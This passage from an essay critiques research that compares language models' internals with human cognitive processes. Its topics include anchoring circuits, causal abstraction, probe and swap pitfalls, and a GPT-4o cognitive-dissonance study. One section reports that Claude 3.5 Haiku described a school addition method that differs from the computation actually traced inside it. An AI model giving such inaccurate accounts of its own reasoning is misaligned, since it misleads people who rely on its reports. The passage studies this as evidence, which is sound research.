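The results don't fully support this conclusion. Adding noise to the anchor removes the number, and the divergence measures any change in the probabilities, whichever way the estimate moves. Restoring the anchor therefore shows that the model uses it, but not that it pulls the estimate towards the anchor's value. Swapping 10 for 65 and measuring the change in the estimate would have tested that.

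One would also expect an effect at the anchor's own position to appear in the early layers, because attention has to carry the number to later positions before it can influence the answer. After that, restoring the activations at the original position makes little difference, even if the model has yet to combine the anchor with anything else. This would be true whether the anchor led the model to recall facts or the model adjusted from it step by step.

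Ten questions are a small sample. Even if all ten had shown the pattern, up to 26% of the questions on which this model anchors could lack it, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26). For the six comparison questions alone, the figure is 39%. An average over ten questions may also be unstable. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated exact patching effects in GPT-2 Small and found that they varied widely between prompts of the same type.

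Huang and colleagues patched only questions with anchoring, so they also can't tell whether the early effect differs in questions without anchoring. Their study shows that activations at the anchor words in earlier layers can affect this model's answers, but it is too small to establish where anchoring happens in language models generally.

### A hundred questions in four models

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) ran a much larger study, *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*. They took 100 questions from a collection of human anchoring experiments and gave each nine possible answers, including the correct one and both anchors. In one question, the correct answer was 27 days and the anchors were 15 and 49. The models answered with a letter, so each answer was a single token with its own logit.

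A sentence about a slot machine introduced the anchor. The control prompt replaced the number with a string of Xs of the same token length, which kept the two prompts aligned for patching. Owusu and colleagues varied the order of the options because models can favour particular letters or positions. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

To look for circuits, they needed a single number for each prompt, and used the difference between two logits:

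m = logit(correct option) − logit(anchor option)

A lower m means the anchor option competes more strongly with the correct one. The effect of the anchor is m in the anchored prompt minus m in the control. A second measure is how far the model's probability-weighted average estimate moved, as a fraction of the range of options.

| Model | Estimate, low anchor | Estimate, high anchor | Change in m, low anchor | Change in m, high anchor |
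|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, base | −0.112 | +0.134 | −1.28 | −2.29 |
| Qwen, tuned | −0.141 | +0.202 | −3.69 | −7.10 |
| Llama, base | −0.035 | +0.042 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| Llama, tuned | −0.063 | +0.023 | −0.78 | −1.41 |

All four models anchored in both directions, but by very different amounts. A change of −1.28 divides the odds of the correct option against the anchor option by e^1.28, or about 3.6, while a change of −0.12 divides them by about 1.1.

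The two measures don't always agree. Across questions, their correlation was 0.73 for base Qwen and 0.75 for base Llama with high anchors, but only 0.18 for tuned Llama. A circuit for m in tuned Llama may therefore reveal little about why its estimates shift.

The anchor is itself one of the options, so m would also fall if a model favoured any option that repeated a number from the prompt. This fits number priming, but it differs from what people did in the wheel experiment, where the anchors were 10 and 65 and the median answers were 25 and 45. A test could distinguish repeating the anchor from moving towards it by leaving the anchor off the list and checking whether nearby options became more likely.

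Repetition can't fully explain the results, because the anchoring effect sometimes reversed with fewer options. With two options, tuned Qwen's estimate rose by 0.105 after a low anchor and fell by 0.421 after a high one. With three, it still fell by 0.120 after a high anchor. Its estimates shifted in the expected direction after both anchors on only 2% of questions with two options, compared with 12% with three and 66% with nine. Base Llama hardly changed, with 87% for two options and 85% for nine. Owusu and colleagues used nine options partly because anchoring was more consistent with longer lists. That choice is sensible when looking for a circuit, but it means they found the circuit in a format where the bias appears reliably.

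### How much of the effect a circuit recovers

Owusu and colleagues scored the connections, kept the highest-scoring ones as a circuit and tested it by patching. Here the clean run is the control prompt and the corrupted run is the anchored one. They ran the control prompt, left the circuit's activations alone and replaced all the others with activations from the anchored run. They then calculated the circuit's faithfulness:

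faithfulness = (m with the circuit kept − m with nothing kept) / (m with everything kept − m with nothing kept)

In an invented example, m is 2.0 in the control run and −1.0 when every activation comes from the anchored run. Keeping 5% of the connections at their control values gives m = 1.4:

(1.4 − (−1.0)) / (2.0 − (−1.0)) = 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.8

The circuit recovers 80% of the difference that the anchor makes, so its faithfulness is 0.8. A faithfulness above 1 means the circuit overshoots that difference. For example, if m were 2.6, faithfulness would be 1.2.

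Owusu and colleagues plotted faithfulness against the share of connections kept and used the area under the curve to summarise the results across circuits of all sizes. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients did best, scoring between 0.915 and 0.971. Methods that select whole components rather than connections scored between 0.361 and 0.714, and random sets of connections between 0.25 and 0.33.

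Random sets score this high because of how the area is calculated. The largest sizes tested were 50% and 100% of the connections. Even a set that recovers nothing at 50% recovers everything at 100%, and the straight line between those points adds 0.25 to the area. Results for small circuits add little to the score, because sizes up to 5% cover only a twentieth of the horizontal axis. A circuit can therefore have an excellent overall score and still do poorly when it is small.

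The faithfulness of small circuits matters most for the claim that anchoring follows a particular route. The table shows faithfulness for circuits containing 5% of the connections. Each circuit is tested on one model and one anchor direction, but it may have been found using the opposite direction or the other version of the same model.

| Model and anchor tested | Circuit found in the same model with the same anchor | Same model, opposite anchor | Other version, same anchor |
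|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, base, low | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.291 |
| Qwen, tuned, low | 0.890 | 1.743 | 1.863 |
| Llama, base, low | 0.678 | 0.689 | 0.405 |
| Llama, tuned, low | 0.408 | 0.807 | 0.166 |
| Qwen, base, high | 0.998 | 0.991 | 1.103 |
| Qwen, tuned, high | 1.066 | 0.461 | 0.875 |
| Llama, base, high | 0.856 | 0.874 | 1.000 |
| Llama, tuned, high | 0.864 | 0.641 | 0.571 |

Random sets of this size recovered almost nothing, so the selected connections carry much of the anchor's effect on m. This is better evidence for the internal-cause claim than *CogBias* provides, because random directions in that paper did about as well as the learned ones.

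In each model, the circuits for low and high anchors shared about two thirds of their connections (66–71%). The circuits also often worked for the opposite anchor, so Owusu and colleagues suggest that low and high anchors use a shared pathway. The evidence for this is good in the two base models, but in tuned Qwen the circuit for low anchors recovered only 0.461 of the effect of high anchors, and the circuit for high anchors far overshot the effect of low ones. The overall scores don't show such overshoots because values above 1 are capped at 1.

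Transfer between the base and tuned versions was less reliable. The circuit for low anchors in tuned Qwen recovered only 0.291 of the effect in base Qwen, whose own circuit recovered 0.917. Owusu and colleagues conclude that tuning changes which connections matter most. But the base and tuned circuits shared 64–66% of their connections, nearly as many as the low-anchor and high-anchor circuits shared with each other. The overlap between two circuits is therefore a poor guide to whether one can replace the other.

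Some of the failures may also come from inaccurate scores. Owusu and colleagues found that tuned Qwen's circuit for high anchors recovered 0.777 of the low-anchor effect in base Qwen, much more than tuned Qwen's circuit for low anchors did. In tuned Llama, the circuit for high anchors even recovered more of the low-anchor effect (0.807) than the circuit for low anchors did (0.408). Low anchors changed m less in every model, which may have made the important connections harder to identify. A circuit that fails to transfer may therefore be a poor estimate of a pathway that both versions use.

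### Do models with the same bias use the same route?

Owusu and colleagues also added up the scores of the connections that start in each layer. The scores were concentrated in the middle and later layers in both versions of Qwen, but earlier in both versions of Llama, where they dropped sharply after the middle. Within each model, the patterns for low and high anchors were almost identical, with correlations above 0.99.

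Huang and colleagues patched the same tuned Llama, and the two studies roughly agree about it. Owusu and colleagues provide better evidence that the early layers matter in Llama, because they did not restrict their scores to the anchor's position. But Qwen's pattern shows that "shallow" does not describe anchoring well in every model.

Valencia-Clavijo compared models in a different way, by measuring how much each part of the prompt contributes to the answer. He divided prompts into four parts: a scene, such as a wheel stopping, a comparison, a request for an estimate, and the anchor. He then ran six models on all 16 combinations of these parts. The anchor's contribution, called its Banzhaf value, is the average change in an answer's log-probability when the anchor is added to each of the eight combinations without it:

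contribution = (1/8) × sum of [log P(answer, with anchor) − log P(answer, without anchor)]

He averaged this over the answers from 0% to 100%. In GPT-Neo-125M, the expected estimate was higher after the high anchor in all ten versions of the test, but in eight of them the high anchor contributed less than the low one. In Gemma-2B, a higher estimate usually went with a larger contribution. So two models can shift their estimates in the same direction while the anchor's measured contribution changes in opposite directions.

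This disagreement may come from how the average is calculated rather than from different processes. The average counts all 101 answers equally, so if an anchor of 65 makes answers near 65 more likely and many others less likely, the average can fall even as the expected estimate rises. The study also doesn't look inside the model, and Valencia-Clavijo writes that it does not identify internal mechanisms or imply that models reproduce those behind human anchoring.

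A study of another bias suggests that pathways can also change within a model. In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) looked at "us versus them" bias, the tendency to continue a text more positively after "we" than after "they". They gave prompts such as "Consider yourself liberals. We are so" to Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and two GPT-2 models, and compared the probabilities of positive and negative next words. They then listed the 300 highest-scoring connections for positivity after "we" and for negativity after "they".

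The two lists shared 76% of their connections in GPT-2 Small but only 33% in Llama-3, where chance would give about 0.05%. Further training sometimes changed the lists a lot. After training on Shakespeare's works, GPT-2 Small kept 92% of its "we" list and Llama-2 kept 2%. After training designed to reduce the bias, GPT-2 Small kept 98% of its "we" list and Llama-3 kept none. Yet Llama-3 kept 84% of the list for both kinds of prompt together, so how stable a circuit looks depends on which prompts are used to define it.

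Prama and colleagues compared the lists without testing whether an old circuit still worked in the retrained model, so it is doubtful that the bias itself moved to a different route each time. Their smaller circuits, with 30 connections, also reproduced the bias poorly. Under the researchers' preferred settings, these circuits' scores differed from the full model's by 61–86%.

Patching gives better evidence that the selected connections matter. Corrupting the top 1% of connections in Llama-3 reduced the bias score by 35.6%, while corrupting random ones reduced it by 9.9%. Patching also damaged the models' general abilities, which Prama and colleagues take as a sign that the bias is entangled with ordinary language processing. But patching random connections often did as much damage. In Llama-2, scores on a test of sensible text continuations fell by 64% with the selected connections and 66%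 with random ones. The damage may therefore come from patching so many connections at once. Prama and colleagues do not claim that the models have social identities or think about groups as people do.

### Does a different route mean a different process?

If Qwen and Llama process anchors differently at some level of description, people can share a process at that level with at most one of them. Both models shift their estimates towards anchors as people do, so at least one would match people's behaviour without sharing their process. This would raise P(E | R), the probability of a match if the processes differ, and so lower the likelihood ratio in Bayes' theorem.

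The argument weakens the evidence from closer matches to human behaviour more than the evidence from a bare shift towards the anchor, which was already weak. For example, if both models also reproduced the New York temperature pattern but did so by different processes, that pattern would be weaker evidence for selective accessibility in either of them.

Two models whose circuits look different can still use the same algorithm, but in different layers. For example, Qwen, which has 28 layers, might average its own guess with the anchor in layer 20, while Llama, which has 32, might do so in layer 10.

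Makou and colleagues found evidence for this reply within single models. They used a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to continue with D. They looked for circuits in five models, using common words in some prompts and rare ones in others. The circuits had different connections, but a circuit found with words of one frequency generally worked on words of other frequencies too. In the four larger models, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Swapping internal activations between common and rare words also didn't disrupt the task.

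To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and to give a memorised answer after another. Here the tests found differences in both the connections and what the circuits did. The similar results for common and rare words were therefore probably not due to insensitive tests. (Whether a behaviour has one correct circuit at all is a further problem.)

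Given the copying result, the different depths in Qwen and Llama are weak evidence that the models use different algorithms. The result doesn't show that the algorithms are the same, because Makou and colleagues compared circuits within each model, where activations can be swapped directly. Activations from Qwen would have to be translated before they could be used in Llama.

Two circuits could run different algorithms even if they were in the same layers. One model might average its own guess with the anchor, while another might adjust from the anchor in steps, but both would have to carry the number from the prompt to where they compute the answer. Owusu and colleagues' circuits show which connections carry the anchor's effect, but not which of these calculations the model does.

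## Testing a model's internals against a theory of the human process

Researchers can use causal abstraction to find out what a model calculates with an anchor. They start with a theory of the process and check whether the model's activations have the roles that the theory describes. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) uses patching to find roughly where information flows, and then causal abstraction to test what that information is.

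### How causal abstraction works

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes the method in three steps. Researchers write the proposed process as a small algorithm, with variables and a rule for calculating each one. They match each variable to a place in the network, such as the activations at one position in one layer. Then they swap the activations at that place between two runs, make the corresponding change in the algorithm, and compare the outputs.

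Their example is a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it first adds x and y, stores the sum at some location L, and then adds z. Given 1, 2 and 3, the network outputs 6. The researchers run it again on 4, 5 and 6, and copy the activations at L from this second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, L now holds 4 + 5 = 9, the network adds the 3 from the first run, and the output changes from 6 to 12.

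A single swap proves little. A network that stored y + z at L would also answer 12 here, because 1 + (5 + 6) = 12. If the second run used 4, 5 and 9 instead, the hypothesis would still imply 12, but the rival would imply 1 + (5 + 9) = 15. Geiger and colleagues therefore require a match for every pair of inputs. In general, an algorithm describes a network correctly if, for every permitted swap:

translation of (network after the swap) = algorithm after the corresponding change

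The match is rarely perfect, so researchers usually report the share of swaps on which the two agree, as *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) explains:

interchange intervention accuracy = swaps with the same output / all swaps tried

This score needs a baseline. If a task has two equally common answers, a network unrelated to the algorithm can still match its answers about half the time.

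Geiger, Lu and colleagues used the method on two networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A network based on the language model BERT got 88% right on a hard test, and an older type of network got 46%. The proposed algorithm compares the two sentences phrase by phrase and combines the results. The swaps showed that the BERT network partly followed this structure and the older one did not.

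The method has also confirmed an algorithm that psychologists might propose for people. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a task with two pairs of objects. The task is to say whether both pairs have the same relation, which can be "same" or "different". People and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not managed it. A natural algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair match, then compares the two results. Some researchers had argued that neural networks could not learn the task in a general way. A small network did learn it, and swaps showed that it had the intermediate results the algorithm requires.

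But the researchers could not match those results to separate groups of artificial neurons, so they had to rotate the activations first. Suppose a network has two neurons with activations p and q, and stores one result in p + q and another in p − q. Swapping p alone would disturb both results. If researchers use the sum and the difference as coordinates, they can swap either result by itself. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) presents a method for finding a suitable rotation by training.

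### A test for anchoring

The following test is constructed to show how one could apply causal abstraction to anchoring, and all its numbers are invented. Suppose a model estimates the length of the Mississippi at 2,000 miles without an anchor, 1,800 after comparing it with 1,200, and 3,000 after comparing it with 6,000. At least three of the processes proposed for people could produce these answers:

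- **A running estimate.** The model adjusts from the anchor in steps until it reaches a plausible number, which here means anything from 1,800 to 3,000 miles.
- **Available facts.** The model bases its estimate on facts that fit the anchor. After 6,000, these are facts about a very long river.
- **A bare number.** The anchor raises the probability of numbers near it, whatever the question. If it gets a quarter of the weight, the average answers are 0.75 × 2,000 + 0.25 × 1,200 = 1,800 and 0.75 × 2,000 + 0.25 × 6,000 = 3,000.

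Swapping activations at the anchor's position in an early layer would change the estimate under all three accounts, so researchers have to swap activations further along, after the model has made the comparison. They also have to block attention to the original anchor from then on, or the model could read the number again.

Copying activations between two prompts would test whether comparing the Mississippi's length with a high number makes facts about a very long river more available to the model. Both prompts ask for the comparison, one with 1,200 and the other with 6,000, and then ask what percentage of the river a rower could cover in a month. Researchers would copy the activations that follow the comparison from the 6,000 run into the 1,200 run. If those activations carry facts about a very long river, the percentage should fall, because a month of rowing covers a smaller share of a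 longer river. If they carry only the number 6,000, or a running estimate that starts there, the percentage should rise or stay the same.

Another swap would test for a running estimate, using two prompts that both contain the number 6,000, one about the length of the Mississippi and the other about the Nile. Suppose the model treats any length from 3,500 to 4,500 miles as plausible for the Nile. If it adjusts a running estimate down from 6,000, it would normally stop at 4,500 for the Nile. It would have to adjust further for the Mississippi, so its estimate might be 4,000 in some layer. Researchers would copy the activations carrying that estimate into the Nile run. Since 4,000 is already plausible for the Nile, the model should now answer 4,000. If the activations carry only the number from the prompt, the swap replaces one 6,000 with another and the answer should not change.

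| Swap | Running estimate | Available facts | Bare number |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the 6,000 run to the 1,200 run, asking for a percentage | Rises or stays the same | Falls | Rises or stays the same |
| From the Mississippi to the Nile, both with 6,000 | Falls from 4,500 to 4,000 | No exact prediction | Stays the same |

An unchanged answer could also mean that the researchers chose the wrong place to swap. To rule this out, they would have to show that swapping there changes the answer when the two prompts contain different numbers. The model might also use two of the processes at once, in which case neither alone would explain the results of all the swaps.

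*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes that researchers typically need a complete algorithm before they can begin a test like this. Psychologists' accounts of anchoring leave many details unspecified, including how large the steps of adjustment are and which facts an anchor brings to mind. Researchers would have to supply these details themselves, so a failed test might refute only what they had added.

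A model that passed the test for a running estimate would be using the process that Epley and Gilovich proposed for people. But the experiments in which time limits did not increase anchoring give reason to doubt that people use it. The evidence for this process would be much more direct in the model than in people, because nobody can swap the corresponding states between two people.

### What researchers have tested so far

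No study seems to have tested a model in this way for anchoring, the content effect or any other human bias in judgement. The closest work is on structural priming, which is a preference in language. People who have just heard "I gave a book to her" are more likely to use the same structure in their next sentence, instead of the structure of "I gave her a book". Psychologists have two main explanations for this. One is that a recently used structure stays active for a while. The other is that people learn from prediction errors. The process signature of the second explanation is that a structure should prime more strongly when it is unusual for its verb, because people expect it less.

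Earlier work had found this signature in language models when the priming sentences were in the prompt. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, looked for its internal cause in three Llama models. They averaged the activations at the verb over prompts that repeated one verb in one structure, then added this average to the activations in a run without priming sentences. In Llama-2-13B, which has 40 layers, this shifted the model's preference towards that structure from about layer 15 onwards.

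They then looked for a direction in these averages that represented each verb's usual preference, and edited each verb's value along it. Reversing the value for all 22 verbs reversed the relation between a verb's usual preference and the priming, and giving all the verbs the same value removed it. The edits therefore changed a quantity that affects the model's choice of structure, and changed it by degrees, as a test of anchoring would also have to do.

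But the added activations did not reproduce the signature. A structure primed more strongly when it was usual for its verb, whereas learning from errors implies the opposite. Zhou and colleagues could produce the expected pattern by editing a direction in the activations that resembled a prediction error, so the information was present. They suggest that adding activations imitates a structure that stays active, while learning from errors may need another mechanism. They caution that activations from another position might give a different result. Their study shows how testing for a signature from psychology can reveal that researchers have found only part of a process, even when their intervention changes behaviour in the right direction.

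Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, tested eight models against a psychological theory that people become jealous when someone outdoes them in an area that matters to their self-image. They found directions for the other person's superiority and for the importance of the area, and steering along them changed how the models judged jealousy. As a control, they varied the day of the week, which should make no difference.

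Shou and Guan conclude that the models' representations of jealousy are broadly consistent with the human ones. This evidence is weak because people often write about why someone is jealous, and a model could learn which conditions matter from such text. The conclusion also treats two different processes as one. Shou and Guan describe jealousy in the models as a linear combination of superiority and importance, but also call superiority the trigger and importance a multiplier. In a linear combination, importance adds the same amount whether or not the other person is superior, while a multiplier would add nothing without the trigger. An experiment on the model's internals could distinguish the two by removing the representation of superiority and then increasing importance.

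Other studies find similarities between a model's internals and people without testing a sequence of steps. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues asked 12 models how similar pairs of years between 1525 and 2524 were. Larger models tended to treat years as more alike the further they were from the present, roughly following the logarithmic scale on which people perceive many quantities. In the ten models whose internals they could examine, the researchers also found neurons that responded more to years than to ordinary numbers. In several of the larger models, these neurons were least active around a reference year and became more active roughly with the logarithm of the distance from it. In one layer of Qwen2.5-72B, that curve explained about 76% of the variation for past years.

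However, that was the best-fitting layer, and a correlation does not show that the neurons produce the judgements. Li and colleagues also found a non-linear arrangement of years in models that only turn text into numerical representations. They take this to mean that the training text already has such a structure. The similarity to people may therefore come from how often, and in what contexts, people write about different years.

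Reading times may be better evidence, because ordinary text does not record them and a model could hardly have copied them from its training data. Richard Lewis examines how a language model retrieves earlier words while it processes a sentence. According to the University of Michigan, where he works, these retrieval patterns predict how long people's eyes rest on particular words, though nobody trained the models to do this.

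Still, predicting reading times from a model's internal steps shows only that those steps correlate with people's behaviour. A word that is hard to connect with the rest of a sentence might cause a lot of retrieval in a model but slow a reader down for another reason. The university's article also gives no figure for the predictions' accuracy. If the correlation holds up, it would support a shared process at a fairly general level, such as retrieving earlier words when a later one depends on them, but it would not show that models and people process an anchor in the same way.

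### When the answer and the explanation both mislead

A model's internals can also be evidence against a process that its behaviour suggests. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used two routes in parallel, one to estimate the sum and the other to work out that its last digit was 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

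The correct sum and the explanation both fit the school method, so someone who saw only the model's text might reasonably have concluded that it adds as a schoolchild does. But the model could have learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and to add because that helped it predict the results. Nothing in its training required its explanation to match its method. Similarly, a model's statement that it started from 1,200 and adjusted upwards is poor evidence that it kept a running estimate.

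People's explanations have the same weakness. In the ID-number experiment, most students wrongly denied that the number had affected them. Researchers who compare a model's stated reasoning with a person's may therefore be comparing two inaccurate reports.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that language models have internal states that serve some of the functions of human concepts, and that models can replace memorised facts with a compact procedure. But the simpler mechanisms remain, so a model may use memorised fragments, shallow rules of thumb and a general procedure in parallel. The two authors think this mixture is a general difference between language models and human cognition.

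A model could match people on some questions by a human-like process and on others by a memorised shortcut. If so, it would be too broad to claim that the model shares a process with people, and researchers would have to specify the inputs on which it does. Such a mixture would not be enough to show that the model differs from people, because people may mix processes too. Psychologists think that selective accessibility and adjustment may both operate in one person, and people who know that 6 + 9 ends in 5 can use this to check a sum. To show a difference, researchers would have to compare which mechanisms each mixture contains and how they combine.

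### More than one algorithm can fit

A more basic problem for causal abstraction is that several incompatible algorithms may pass the same kind of test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One can calculate it as "either input, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The networks were small enough for the researchers to check every candidate explanation.

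In one study, researchers found many circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and several consistent interpretations of a single circuit. Both candidate algorithms they tested predicted the effects of swapping internal activations with perfect accuracy, each in more than one place in the network. So complete access to the network and a perfect score were not enough to determine which algorithm it used.

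Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could accept this and ask only that an explanation help them predict or control the network. That standard is sensible for someone who wants to reduce a model's anchoring, but it isn't enough to show that the model and people share a process. If a running estimate and a bare number both fit the model, researchers cannot tell which of them it shares with people.

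A better reply is that XOR has only four possible inputs, so two algorithms have few opportunities to differ. Anchoring questions allow thousands of combinations of numbers and subjects, and researchers can choose swaps for which the rival processes imply different answers. The same place in the model cannot then pass the test for both processes. A running estimate could still pass in one layer and a bare number in another, and a large model has many more places to search than a tiny one. Researchers would therefore have to look for every rival process as thoroughly as for the one they favour.

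### A flexible enough translation fits anything

An apparent match between a model and a theory can also come from the translation between activations and variables rather than from the model's own process. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, researchers can map any neural network to any algorithm if they allow translations of any complexity. In one of their tasks, a model has to continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found translations that reached 100% accuracy on swaps in language models with random weights, which had not learned anything.

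Anderson's proof also used a translation, which turned one theory of mental images into another that predicts the same behaviour. In both cases, the result depends on which translations researchers allow. Sutter and colleagues' problem does not arise if researchers allow only linear translations, such as rotations. But a model may not store everything in a linear form, so such a strict limit could make them miss a process that is there. The paper's title refers to this dilemma.

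Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the proof and grant that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some translation fits. But they argue that an explanation must also predict what the network will do in new cases. A child who solves the task with pairs of shapes and faces by comparing relations should also solve it with arrows. If she fails, the algorithm did not describe her ability. In the same way, there is no reason to expect a translation merely fitted to one set of inputs to work on others.

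This reply seems right, and it suggests how to run the anchoring test. Researchers could find a linear translation using questions about rivers, then use it unchanged on questions about buildings and prices. They could also repeat the procedure on a copy of the model with random weights, much as Hewitt and Liang trained probes on random labels. If the random copy scored as well, the score would be due to the translation rather than to anything the model had learned. Considering only linear translations is reasonable for now, since Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no case in which a large pretrained language model stored such a variable in a non-linear form.

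### Waking a dormant route

Even a simple linear swap can change the answer through a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed this for swaps along selected directions in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers. The first is 1 after a high anchor and 0 after a low one, but no later step uses it. The second affects the answer, but it is always 0 in ordinary runs. The activations are (1, 0) after a high anchor and (0, 0) after a low one, so the anchor does not affect the answer through either number.

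Now suppose the researchers choose the direction (1, 1) and swap only the part of the activations that lies along it. Copying this part from the high-anchor run into the low-anchor run gives:

(0, 0) + 0.5 × (1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5)

The second number is now 0.5, so the answer changes. The researchers have created this effect themselves, but it can look like the way the anchor normally affects the model. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that researchers can also make the opposite mistake and miss a route that the model uses, if a second route hides the effect of removing it.

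Makelov and colleagues conclude that researchers need more evidence that the model uses the direction, not that such swaps are useless. An easy check in the example is to swap all the activations. This gives (1, 0), a state that occurs in ordinary runs, and the answer does not change. A search for the half-adjusted estimate in the Nile test would need the same check, especially because a training procedure that looks for any direction that changes the answer could easily find a dormant one.

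### Does the study of internals need behaviour first?

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue more broadly in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that current methods are too fragile to show whether language models have beliefs, desires or intentions. Researchers usually list what a belief should do, such as tracking the truth and guiding behaviour, and then look for an internal state that does it. Friedman and Duede argue that the result depends heavily on which concepts the researchers look for. In a model trained on the board game Othello, for instance, probes gave very different results for "black or white" than for "mine or yours". One classifier that seemed to detect whether a model took a statement to be true failed on statements containing a negation.

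Friedman and Duede also think that probes are too coarse to separate similar mental states. Philosophers distinguish believing something from accepting it for practical purposes, as a lawyer might accept that her client is innocent. Both states guide behaviour and have to be fairly consistent, so a probe may detect either. Acceptance changes with the practical stakes, while belief responds to evidence, so to tell them apart one would have to vary the stakes and the evidence and watch what the system does. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to begin by studying behaviour in many realistic settings and to use internal methods alongside this.

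This criticism is strongest against probes and weaker against swaps, which already use behaviour as their measure of success. It also applies better to beliefs than to biases, because a belief is partly defined by how it varies between contexts, whereas researchers can identify anchoring with one controlled change to a prompt. Varying the setting is still good advice, because a running estimate that appeared only for river lengths, or only when the prompt included the question "longer or shorter?", would be a poor basis for a claim about how the model anchors. Geiger, Harding and Icard similarly ask that an explanation predict new cases.

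Researchers cannot settle every question about process from behaviour, however many settings they try. Suppose a model works out the plausible range and picks the number in it closest to the anchor, instead of adjusting in steps. It would answer 1,800 after an anchor of 1,200 and 3,000 after an anchor of 6,000, and on every question it would give the same answer as a model that adjusts a running estimate. The two processes differ only in their intermediate steps, since only the running estimate passes through 4,000 for the Mississippi. Researchers could detect that difference by copying the half-adjusted state into the Nile run, but not by rewording the question.

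## Overclaiming in published work, and what it costs

Researchers often describe language models in psychological terms without testing any intermediate steps. The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about a similar habit in 1976. He argued that a programmer who names part of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. He suggested using a meaningless name such as "G0034" and seeing whether the programmer could still persuade anyone that the program understood something.

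Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that anthropomorphic terms are widespread in work on language models and becoming more common. They accept that the assumptions behind these terms are often useful, but argue that these assumptions also narrow the research. Two such assumptions are that a model has to reason in ordinary language and that tests written for people are the right tests for models.

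One has to compare a paper's wording with its data to find an overclaim, because counting the terms does not show how many of them are mistakes.

### Cognitive dissonance in GPT-4o

People who argue for a position they disagree with often come to like it more, especially if they believe they chose to argue for it. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, the conflict between their opinion and their behaviour makes them uncomfortable, and changing the opinion relieves the discomfort. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT-4o.

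In the first study, GPT-4o wrote 50 positive essays about Vladimir Putin, 50 negative ones and 50 about the normal distribution. After each essay, it was told to ignore the essay and use its broad knowledge to rate Putin on four seven-point scales. Its ratings were about one standard deviation higher after a positive essay, and about one lower after a negative essay, than after an essay on the normal distribution.

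Lehr and colleagues did not conclude from this shift alone that the model resembled people, because a language model continues a text, and positive text about Putin makes more positive text likely. They therefore ran a second study with 900 conversations. In half of them, they ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay. In the other half, they told it that it could choose freely, but that one kind of essay would be more useful. The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations and the shifts calculated from them.

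| Essay | Rating, no choice | Rating, choice | Shift from unrelated essay, no choice | Shift from unrelated essay, choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.846 | 1.241 | +0.946 | +1.236 |
| Unrelated | −0.100 | 0.005 | – | – |
| Negative | −0.913 | −1.081 | −0.813 | −1.086 |

Offering a choice made the shifts 31% and 34% larger. Lehr and colleagues call this a sharp increase, and it was statistically significant in both directions. Differences in essay quality, as rated by another model, Claude 3.5, did not explain the result. But about three quarters of GPT-4o's shift appeared without any choice, whereas people who write under orders usually change their opinions little or not at all. Lehr and colleagues acknowledge this difference and suggest that the influence of the preceding text may be a second cause.

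They also report that the effects were far larger than those in people. That comparison is unreliable because the standard measure, Cohen's d, divides the shift by the spread of the answers. In an invented example, a one-point shift gives a d of 2.5 if the standard deviation is 0.4, but 0.67 if it is 1.5. Repeated answers from one model probably vary much less than answers from people with different politics, so the same shift produces a larger d.

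### From a choice effect to a self

Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o shows "a functional analog of humanlike selfhood". They argue that choice can only matter if there is an agent, at least as a point of reference, who made it. They add that the results do not indicate consciousness or free will, and that nobody knows how closely the model's behaviour reflects the human mechanism. But they also write that GPT-4o has developed "kernels of a human-like motivational drive". The title also became bolder, changing from patterns of "cognitive consistency" in the preprint to "cognitive dissonance" in the published version, which is the name of one explanation for such patterns.

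The choice effect could have a much simpler explanation. An essay someone chose to write is better evidence of her opinion than one her boss ordered. A model that has learned this from human text would predict more extreme opinions after a free choice, whether the writer was the model itself or someone else. To test this, researchers could tell the model that a woman called Anna either chose to write the essay or had to, then ask how she would rate Putin. If choice changed Anna's predicted ratings as much as it changed GPT-4o's own, the effect would be no reason to think the model has a self.

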